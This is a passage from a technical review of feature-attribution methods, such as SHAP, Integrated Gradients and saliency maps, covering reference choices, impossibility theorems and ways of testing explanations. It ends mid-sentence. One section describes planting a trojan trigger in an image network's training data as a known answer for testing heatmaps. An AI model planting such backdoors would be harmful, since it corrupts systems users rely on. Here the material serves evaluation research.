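They illustrate the difference with a linear model, trained on health survey data, that predicts whether people will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under the marginal rule, but it got some under the conditional rule because it is correlated with variables in the model, and the other variables got relatively less. The conditional scores therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. If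 our lender stored a second copy of deposits, the conditional credit for savings would fall from 1 to 0.67, even though the model had not changed.

Their example for being true to the model is a lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on peer-to-peer loans and ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value. They then set up to ten variables to their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain, since a variable's marginal value in such a model is the change in the log odds of default when that variable moves to its average. But the result still matters to an applicant who wants to know which changes would affect the lender's decision.

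The experiment on being true to the data used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, was trained to predict the response. The conditional rule found more of the 40 genes because it shares credit with correlated genes that the model left out. This would help a biologist choose genes for further tests, since the model may have picked the wrong member of a group.

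However, changing the model could give much the same benefit. An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with the marginal rule. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional rule took six hours. For scientific work, training a different model may therefore be better than using a different value function.

Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that the conditional rule describes the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no variables about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those variables. Averaged over the data, the conditional scores agreed with the gain in accuracy from adding each variable. The scores are therefore useful for finding out which variables predict the outcome, which is a different question from how one trained model uses them.

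The two sides also draw opposite conclusions about fairness. Frye and colleagues compared two networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They had trained the second not to depend on the person's recorded sex, but it made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the data. The marginal rule gave sex no credit in the second network, while the conditional rule gave similar explanations for both networks.

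They think the marginal result hides a bias. Sundararajan and Najmi would presumably call it correct, since the second network does not use sex. An auditor could reasonably want to know both whether a model uses sex and whether it gets the same information from other variables. Each question needs a different rule. Chen and colleagues add that an auditor can find such substitutes in other ways, such as checking which variables are correlated with sex.

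*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which uses knowledge of cause and effect. For example, if longer tenure raises people's incomes, setting tenure to a new value should change income too. If two variables are related only because they have a common cause, setting one does not change the other, and the result is the same as under the marginal rule. This rule suits questions about what would happen if a person actually changed something, but it requires a causal diagram that many analysts do not have.

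### What the software does

Many users never choose a rule and get their software's default. Many implementations of gradient methods use a reference of all zeros, according to a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey. When Janzing and colleagues tested the standard Python package SHAP in 2019, it used the marginal rule for KernelSHAP. They also report that its tree explainer had by then changed to the same rule. The R package shapr, by Aas and colleagues, estimates the conditional rule.

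The older TreeSHAP algorithm, which follows the branches of the tree, does not fully implement either rule. Its designers meant it to account for some of the dependence between variables, but Aas and colleagues found it barely more accurate than KernelSHAP when judged by the conditional rule, and sometimes worse. Since defaults can change between versions, a published explanation should include the rule and the reference data as well as the package name.

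### Settling the choice for a given use

Each rule defines its own correct answer, so more experiments can show only which rule works better for a particular task, such as finding genes that later prove to matter or telling applicants which changes would get them a loan.

An analyst can first check whether the choice of rule matters. If the variables are nearly independent, the two rules give nearly the same scores. If only a few are closely related, adding up their scores may be enough. In the example with deposits, savings and deposits together get 2 points under both rules. Adding up scores does not always work, however. In the mortgage model, even the totals for whole groups had opposite signs under the two rules.

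If the difference remains, the choice depends on what the reader wants to know. The marginal rule is better for a loan officer who has to explain how the lender's formula produced a score, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the combinations of values the rule creates. A researcher who wants to know which variables carry information about repayment is better served by the conditional rule, or by a model that spreads its weights over related variables.

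The reference then has to give a comparison the reader cares about. A refused applicant may learn most from a comparison with people who got a loan, while a bank checking its portfolio may prefer a comparison with the average customer. In either case, the explanation should name the comparison, for example "4 points more than an applicant with average savings".

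## Second point of dispute: whether one number per variable is enough

Even when everyone agrees on the reference, a list of attributions leaves out much of what a model does. Suppose another lender scores applicants with

score = 4 × min(savings, 1) + tenure + 2 × income

We call this the additive formula because each variable has its own term. Our applicant again scores 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. With a reference of 0 for every variable, SHAP and Integrated Gradients again both give her (4, 1, 2). The two lenders would send her the same explanation, although their formulas respond differently when her circumstances change.

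| | Original formula | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|
| Score now | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP attributions | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 1, 2) |
| Plain gradient | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Score if income falls to 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Score if tenure rises to 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Score if tenure and income both fall to 0 | 4 | 4 |

Losing her income would lower her score by 3 points with the original lender and by 2 with the other. SHAP starts from the scores of eight combinations of variables and reduces them to three numbers, which means that many different formulas must produce the same three numbers. With 20 variables, it reduces more than a million scores to 20 numbers.

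### Inferring how a model responds to a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim study what attributions can tell us about how a model responds to a change in one variable. An applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a variable would improve her score, a question researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis at all. People use attributions to answer such questions. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

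The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means only that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, the method gives each variable the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The savings term alone shows the main idea. Here are three possible versions of it, each worth 0 points at savings of 0 and 4 points at savings of 2.

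| Savings term | Points at 2 | Points at 2.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × min(savings, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × savings | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| rises to 6 at savings of 1, then falls by 2 per unit | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Completeness and linearity make the attribution 4 in every row, because it must equal the points at 2 minus the points at 0. But saving more would leave the applicant's score unchanged with one lender, raise it with another and lower it with the third. Conversely, a lender could keep the term flat around 2 and change its value at 0, which would give savings any attribution without affecting how the score responds to small changes in savings.

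The general proof does this for any variable and any behaviour near the input. It requires a reference that lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

The conclusion covers rules for answering a yes-or-no question, such as "more savings would help if the attribution is positive". Any such rule has two success rates, one for models where the true answer is yes and one for models where it is no, and the theorem takes the worst case for each. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering yes gives 100% and 0%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on complete and linear attributions can have two rates that add up to more than 100%, so in this sense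 users can do no better than guess.

A worst case can be very unlike the models people train, so the paper also averages over simple models of the form a × xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable reference, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter but less than half of the time. The plain gradient is always correct about sufficiently small changes.

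The researchers also tested trained networks on five tables, including wine and credit data, and three standard image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used each method to explain every network's output on 20 test examples. Then they changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the network's output, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds normal noise did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods performed close to guessing on images.

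The results for tables partly reflect the difference between sensitivity and contribution, because the experiment tested changes near the input, which favoured methods that measure slopes. But this doesn't explain why the gradient also failed on images, or justify the common practice of reading a positive attribution as advice to increase a variable.

Some descriptions of the theorems are too broad. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata", and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorems limit what a user can infer from methods with these two properties, and don't establish whether two such methods must disagree. The theorems also go further than the no-free-lunch theorem, which guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood,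 possibly a distant one.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model to answer it. For our applicant, a single run with savings set to 2.5 shows whether raising them to that level would help. Broader questions, such as whether ten pixels of a watermark matter, need more runs. For that question, they calculate that if the model's slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

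### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether a reader learns anything substantial about the model from an explanation. Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. Once she learns her score, she can rule out every tree that would have given her a different one, and the explanation then lets her rule out every tree that would have produced a different explanation. Their definition compares the set of functions that remain after she learns the score with the set that remain after she also gets the explanation.

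The explanation is informative if the trees that remain are less flexible as a group than they were before she saw it. The researchers measure flexibility with Rademacher complexity. They draw some random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by coin toss, and measure how closely the best function in the group can match the labels, averaged over many draws. If the remaining trees match random labels just as well as before, the explanation does not constrain the model's behaviour elsewhere, even if it ruled out some trees.

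The table shows the main results. It includes two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. Anchors are rules such as "applicants with savings above 1 are approved", and counterfactuals are inputs that get a different decision.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | all differentiable functions; linear functions with tiny ripples | linear functions; functions with limited slopes that change slowly |
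| SHAP, marginal rule | trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees, one per variable | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of unlimited depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | even trees of unlimited depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | even trees of unlimited depth |

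The results for the gradient are easy to understand, because if slopes can change arbitrarily fast, the slope at one point doesn't constrain the slope at a nearby point. The results for SHAP are less obvious because SHAP uses the model's output across the whole population. But its values for our applicant depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one of her exact values. A deep enough tree can therefore give everyone else any scores without changing her SHAP values, as long as the average stays the same.

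Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient and expect many of their results to extend to gradients smoothed over a small neighbourhood. They have not proved this for simple equations fitted to a model, and the masked copies in the usual version of LIME are often far from the input.

The anchors and nearest counterfactuals that work for every tree all guarantee the model's decision throughout a region. The paper suggests adding a similar guarantee to gradients. A lender could state that the gradient changes by no more than a certain amount within a certain distance of the applicant. This makes the gradient informative for all functions with limited slopes, which it isn't on its own. The lender could instead disclose that the model is simple, for example by giving the depth of its trees.

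The researchers conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer adds such information. They single out Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation. That is a strong conclusion from a definition with only two outcomes. A gradient counts as informative if there is any fixed limit on how fast slopes change, however high, so an "informative" gradient can reveal almost nothing in practice. The definition also measures what an explanation reveals about other inputs, whereas a loan officer may only want to account for one score of 7. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that these methods all probe the model at other inputs. Their argument is convincing for an auditor, who has to judge how the lender treats people in general.

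### Shapley values as measures of importance

Other critics object to Shapley values in particular. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show that the values are least helpful when a model multiplies variables together. If the variables are independent and each has a mean of 0, every variable in the product gets the same attribution, whatever its value.

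An applicant with tenure of 4 and income of 0.5 gets 4 points from the product term 2 × tenure × income, and SHAP credits 2 points to each variable. But another 0.1 of income would add 0.8 points to this term, while another 0.1 of tenure would add only 0.1. A defender of SHAP can reply that the even split is reasonable, since the applicant would lose all 4 points if either variable fell to 0.

The paper also gives an example in which the model's output is 2 − (x − 1)² and its only variable, x, is normally distributed with an average of 0. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. She may decide to increase x further because it is above average and its attribution is positive. But 2 is the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower her output.

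Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want an average over every possible comparison. They borrow an example from philosophy about a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and with at least one of two mutations. People prefer to name the temperature as the cause, because the long wings could not have developed without it, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature gets the largest value, as people would expect, but a reader cannot tell from 2/3 that the temperature was necessary.

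One reply is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The results then depend on how much the analyst knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. They prefer methods designed for specific uses.

### Irrelevant variables that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more formal objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from sets of variables that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the output stays the same if those variables keep their values, however the others change. Such a set is irreducible if removing any variable from it breaks the guarantee. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

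An irrelevant variable can get a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant one can get 0, and both can happen in the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant variables can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. A scoring rule with two variables shows the same problem with less arithmetic.

Suppose a lender gives a score of 1 to everyone with a guarantor. People without a guarantor score 4 if they have no debts and 0 if they have debts. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 1.5. An applicant has both a guarantor and debts, and scores 1.

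| What is known about her | Average score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 |
| guarantor | 1 |
| debts | 0.5 |
| guarantor and debts | 1 |

Learning that she has a guarantor lowers the estimate of her score by 0.5 if we learn it before her debts and raises it by 0.5 if we learn it after, so the guarantor's Shapley value is 0. Learning about her debts lowers the estimate by 1 if we learn about them first and doesn't change it if we learn about them second, so their Shapley value is −0.5. But having a guarantor is enough to give her a score of 1, and paying off her debts would not change it. The Shapley values therefore make the debts appear to explain everything, even though only the guarantor is relevant.

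*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem arises because Shapley values count every set of variables, including some that should not be considered. Its verdict that the whole concept is "fundamentally flawed" goes further than the example supports. SHAP's values, including the −0.5, correctly divide the difference between her score and the average, which is what SHAP is meant to do. But the guarantor's 0 is the average of two opposite effects, and a reader would naturally take it to mean no effect at all.

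Changing the value function can remove the problem. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the variables in S guarantee the score and 0 otherwise. The guarantor then gets 1 and the debts get 0. But these numbers no longer add up to a difference in points, and finding out what guarantees a complex model's output can take a lot of computation. Changing the reference can also help. If the reference is someone with the same debts and no guarantor, the applicant scores 1 point more, and the guarantor gets all of it. But if the reference is someone with neither, she scores 3 points less. The guarantor then gets −1 and the debts get −2, so the irrelevant variable again gets the number that is larger in absolute value.

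Huang and Marques-Silva propose another measure of importance that is consistent with relevance, and they expect it to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees. It suits people who want to know which variables their result depends on. Someone who must explain the size of a score still needs a method that divides the score among the variables.

### Adding interactions to the equation

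A more constructive response is to keep the fitted equation and add terms for groups of variables. For the original loan formula, with switches for savings, tenure and income, the equation becomes

4z₁ + 0z₂ + 1z₃ + 2z₂z₃

The last term adds 2 points when tenure and income are both present. With it, the equation matches all eight scores exactly, whereas the SHAP equation missed four. For the additive formula, the equation is 4z₁ + 1z₂ + 2z₃, with no interaction term, so the two lenders' explanations now differ.

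A full equation of this kind has a term for every subset of variables, so researchers usually limit the size of the subsets and need a rule for effects that involve larger ones. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the terms for subsets below the maximum size unchanged and divides the effect of each larger subset equally among the maximum-size subsets it contains. With a maximum size of one, this gives the ordinary Shapley values.

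Suppose the lender adds a bonus of 3 points that requires all three variables, and the analyst allows pairs. Each of the three pairs gets 1 point of the bonus. The equation is then

4z₁ + 0z₂ + 1z₃ + 1z₁z₂ + 1z₁z₃ + 3z₂z₃

It adds up to the new score of 10, but it suggests that savings and tenure are worth something extra as a pair, which is true only when income is present too. The numbers for pairs therefore have the same problem as the numbers for single variables.

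Interaction terms also don't show how small changes in a variable affect the output. The three savings terms from earlier produce the same eight scores when every variable is either at its real value or at 0, so even an equation with every interaction term would be the same for all three.

### Interactions in long texts

Interactions matter a great deal in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number per word give both "never" and "fails" a positive score. An equation with interaction terms can attribute the praise to the two words together.

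Older software that calculates interactions can handle only about 20 variables, because it checks every possible group. SPEX handles about 1,000. It relies on the observation that only a few groups, usually small ones, strongly affect a language model's output. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The outputs then show which groups matter, without SPEX having to check every group.

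Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. They measured how well each method's equation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random maskings of each text. For long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods with one number per variable. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the most important group of three sentences was the same three that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

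The paper also uses SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. That reading is plausible, but the paper didn't test it by other means.

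SPEX has to run the model tens of thousands of times for each explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold with no loss of accuracy. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. In their tests, when one member was removed from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

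Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a lasso equation with one number per variable. The lasso's accuracy also levelled off as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX's kept improving. This is the most direct evidence that one number per variable is not enough for these models, because sampling error would have kept shrinking with more runs. Butler and colleagues also used each method to choose which variables to remove, and removing the ones ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more.

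The comparison is less fair to SHAP. In the earlier SPEX experiments, its equation sometimes predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. But the test used random maskings, which remove about half of a text. The lasso and ProxySPEX learn from maskings of the same kind, whereas SHAP gives most weight to texts that are almost complete or almost empty. A text with half its words missing is unlike anything a person would write, so accuracy on such texts may not show how well an equation explains the model's normal behaviour.

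Both methods rely on assumptions about which groups of inputs matter. SPEX can fail if many groups matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if large groups matter but the smaller groups within them don't.

### The cost in readability

ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its accuracy, which is few compared with the number of possible groups but far more than the 5 to 10 variables that data scientists typically look at. Each term is also hard to read on its own, because its sign changes depending on whether an even or odd number of its words are masked. In this form, the loan score has five terms: a constant of 3, and terms of size 2 for savings, 0.5 for tenure, 1 for income and 0.5 for the tenure-income pair. None of them shows directly that tenure and income are worth 2 points together.

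The analyst can make such an equation easier to read by using a formula to convert it into Shapley values or interaction indices. But both SPEX papers acknowledge that people find interactions harder to understand than single scores, and call for better ways to display them. A list of 200 interactions would also fail LIME's requirement that explanations be simple.

A compromise is to report an interaction only where leaving it out would mislead. One quick check is to compare the points each variable adds to the reference on its own with the points the applicant loses when only that variable is removed. For the original loan formula, the points added are (4, 0, 1) and the points lost are (4, 2, 3). Savings add 4 points either way, so one number describes their contribution well. Tenure adds nothing on its own but 2 points when income is present, which an explanation can mention in one more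 sentence.

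## Third point of dispute: which methods pass tests with known answers

Unlike the loan score, a network that classifies photographs contains millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which pixels mattered. Researchers want an explanation because they don't know how the model behaves, but they need to know that to test the explanation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes this as a paradox.

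Even when a model's formula is readable, the right answer depends on whether you want to measure sensitivity or contribution. Anyone who designs a test with a known answer first has to choose what the test should measure, and a method that measures something else will fail.

### Scrambling the model

The least demanding test checks only whether an explanation depends on the model. Suppose someone replaced the coefficients 4, 2 and 1 in the loan formula with random numbers. If the explanation of the applicant's score stayed the same, it could not have depended on those coefficients.

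Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods on image networks in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images (theirs got more than 95% of them right) but does no better than chance on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

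Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, which counts as a pass. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM, barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without a trained model.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. In heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply slopes by pixel values, so the map of a white digit on black also shows the digit even if the slopes are random. Someone judging by eye could mistake a map from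 an untrained network for a sensible explanation.

These results from 2018 cover only gradient methods on the image networks of that time, not LIME or SHAP. The test is also easy to pass. A method that turned the network's weights into meaningless scores would pass, because its scores would change with the weights.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also questioned the failures, arguing that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images. With a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network relies on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too, because the picture contains nothing else. The correct maps for the two networks could then be nearly the same, so similar maps would not show that the method ignores the model. Photographs with a single object in the centre could have the same effect.

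They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to concentrate on something that an untrained network has no reason to single out:

- They deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the addition and another the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy.
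- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. This network reached about 77% accuracy.

In the last two tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label. In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained network looked clearly different from the maps for a random network.

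Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But its maps still barely changed on ordinary photographs, which are what most users have. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warn against. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that the test is strict enough to help anyone choose between methods.

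### Removing inputs and retraining

A stricter test removes inputs. If a method has found the pixels a network relies on, the network should do worse without them. The simplest version masks the highest-scoring pixels and runs the same network again. However, the network may do worse just because a half-masked photograph is unlike its training images, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

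In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to rule this out with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the method to score the pixels of every image, in both the training and the test data.
2. Mask a fixed share of each image, starting with the highest scores.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on randomly masked images.

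The new network has been trained on masked images, so they are no longer a new kind of input. Masking the pixels that a good method ranks as most important should lower accuracy more than masking random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random masking.

This result was hard to reconcile with the theory behind methods such as Integrated Gradients, so Cai and colleagues re-examined the test in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference. They first confirmed it on three small image datasets. With 90% of each image masked, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random masking.

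They attribute much of this to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the largest positive scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the picture. In an image labelled "kite", some of these pixels lay on the kite. A pixel can get a negative score even if it raises the score for "kite", because it may raise the scores of other classes more and so lower the probability of "kite". A retrained network can learn to recognise kites from the remaining pixels, and its high accuracy then counts against the method.

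Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and masking the rest, so a good method leads to high accuracy. They adjust only the last layer of the original network instead of training a new one, which is about 100 times faster and keeps the test closer to the model that the method explained. They also run a version that removes pixels in order of absolute score. The gap between the two accuracy curves shows how well a method separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones.

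The table shows this gap for two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and Swin-T (a transformer). Higher numbers are better, and random scores would give about 0.

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient × input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over many references | 20.7 | 15.6 |
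| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but hardly better than chance on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that Swin-T's output may be flat along most of the path from the reference to the image, so the flat part dominates the average slope, or that the effects of different pixels may cancel out. Their example of cancellation is the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives both variables 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. But the Shapley values are also 0. The output is 0 at both points, so any complete method that treats the two variables alike must give this answer.

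Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. When the revised test produced this order on the small datasets, they took that as a sign that the test works, so those results cannot serve as independent evidence for the order. The test also masks pixels with the reference that Integrated Gradients uses. Han and colleagues found that this favours the method in similar tests, so it probably does here too. The poor result on Swin-T is more informative, because it contradicts the theory and occurred despite this advantage.

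Cai and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used ROAR to test both, along with three gradient-based methods, on a table of incomes and a table of credit card defaults. He ranked the columns by their average absolute scores, which avoids the problem with negative scores. The five methods performed almost equally, with areas under their accuracy curves of around 0.4 that differed by less than 0.01 on each table.

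On the income data, removing the top-ranked 5% to 10% of columns even raised accuracy for four of the methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam suggests that other columns contained the same information. The main weakness of retraining is that the new model can use such substitutes, so its accuracy depends on what information is left in the data, while the explanation was about what the original model used. If our lender deleted savings but kept the identical column of deposits, a retrained model would lose no accuracy, and ROAR would wrongly indicate that savings had not mattered.

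### Planting the answer in a table

Researchers who generate their own data know which variables matter. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated tables from formulas in which every variable has its own term, like the additive loan formula. They trained neural networks on the tables, explained 1,000 test cases with each method, and measured how closely each variable's scores rose and fell with its true effect. They repeated each setting 200 times.

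DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients with the average as its reference, and the methods based on Shapley values followed the true effects closely. Gradient × input did so for linear effects but was unreliable for nonlinear ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations with the true effects that were near zero for continuous variables and often negative for categorical variables.

The plain gradient could hardly have done better, because the answer key contained contributions, which vary from case to case. The gradient measures slope, and the slope of a straight-line effect is always the same.

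The reference also affected the results. A reference of zero worked well when the data were centred on zero and worse when they were not, but using the average instead fixed the problem. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree more because they use different references than because they differ in quality.

The plain gradient did much better in another of their tests, where each method had to pick out the 10 of 20 variables that had an effect. It was nearly perfect for straight-line effects and categories. A variable that the network ignores has a slope of 0 for everyone, whereas an important variable can have a contribution of 0 for anyone whose value equals the reference, so a ranking by contribution can miss it. Methods with a single reference were weaker for this reason, or because they gave irrelevant variables too much credit. DeepSHAP, which averages over many references, was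 the most reliable of the contribution methods, and it beat the gradient on more complicated effects when there was plenty of training data.

The simulations had no interactions or correlated variables, which cause most of the trouble in practice. Katakam's May 2026 benchmark does include interactions. Each of his three datasets has 20 variables, of which only 5 or 6 determine which of three classes a row belongs to. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the answer key, followed by the share of its total score that went to irrelevant variables.

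| Method | Weighted sums | Curves and products | Mostly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient × input with a filter that removes directions in which the network's slopes are small across the training data. LIME did well on weighted sums, which match the equation it fits, and badly on the rest. It assigned 62% to 63% of the total score to irrelevant variables, which is not much better than the 70% to 75% that would result from giving all 20 variables the same score. The SHAP results are for DeepSHAP and may not apply to KernelSHAP.

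The answer key needs as much scrutiny as the methods. For the two harder datasets, the key is the slope times the input, calculated from the formula that generated the data. For our loan applicant, this key would be (0, 2, 3), and SHAP's (4, 1, 2) would get a rank correlation of −0.5 even though it divides her 7 points correctly. Such a key favors methods built on gradient × input, so it is not surprising that one of them came first.

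The key also describes the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain a trained network. On the harder datasets, Katakam's networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random errors in the labels. They may have used some of the irrelevant variables, so a method that showed this accurately would score lower. Overfitting might also explain why plain gradient × input did worse than SHAP, even though the key should favour gradient × input. An overfitted network's slopes probably vary erratically between points, and SHAP's averaging would smooth them.

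### Planting a trigger in an image network

Images can have planted answers too. To create a trojan, someone adds a small patch, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a wrong label. The trained network then assigns that label to any image containing the trigger, so a good heatmap for such a prediction should highlight the trigger.

In 2023, researchers tried this with 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library. They measured the average difference between each heatmap and a correct map, with a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Most methods came closer to the correct map than an edge detector did most of the time, but all except one were nearly always further from it than a blank image. The exception was a simple method from 2013 that covers one part of the image at a time.

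Scoring worse than a blank image is less damning than it sounds, because a map can do so and still show the trigger clearly. If the trigger covers 1% of the picture, a blank map is wrong only on that 1%, so its average error is 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint score of 0.02 has an average error of about 0.02, twice that of the blank map.

One of the researchers also argues more broadly that heatmaps are little help in predicting what a network will do with very different inputs, because each map covers only one input. For the inputs an analyst already has, he suggests, looking through the test images for patterns in the network's mistakes might be just as informative. He knew of no study that had compared the two approaches. He does mention one success from 2022, in which scores for individual words helped people write texts that fooled a language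 classifier, though this took a great deal of human effort.

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) had already defended saliency maps in *Beyond Faithfulness* in a way that answers part of this criticism. They compare a map to a model's test accuracy, which is useful even though it leaves out most of what the model does. A map is also meant to simplify, and users should choose one that keeps the information they need. Someone comparing a network before and after fine-tuning needs a method that responds to changes in the weights. Someone comparing a single network's behaviour on several images may not need this, and Boggust and colleagues think even guided backpropagation could suit that task.

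The criticism is convincing when the aim is to find unknown faults, because no heatmap will reveal a trigger that none of the test images contains. It is less convincing when someone has to explain a decision already made. Our loan applicant wants to know about her own score, and looking through the lender's other decisions would not show her how many points her savings contributed.

### Intervening inside a language model

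Researchers can also change a variable inside a model and measure what happens. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in October 2026 in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using a sparse autoencoder. This separate network rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, each of which ideally represents one recognisable concept. The researchers used these numbers, rather than the words of a text, as the input variables.

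The experiment had four steps:

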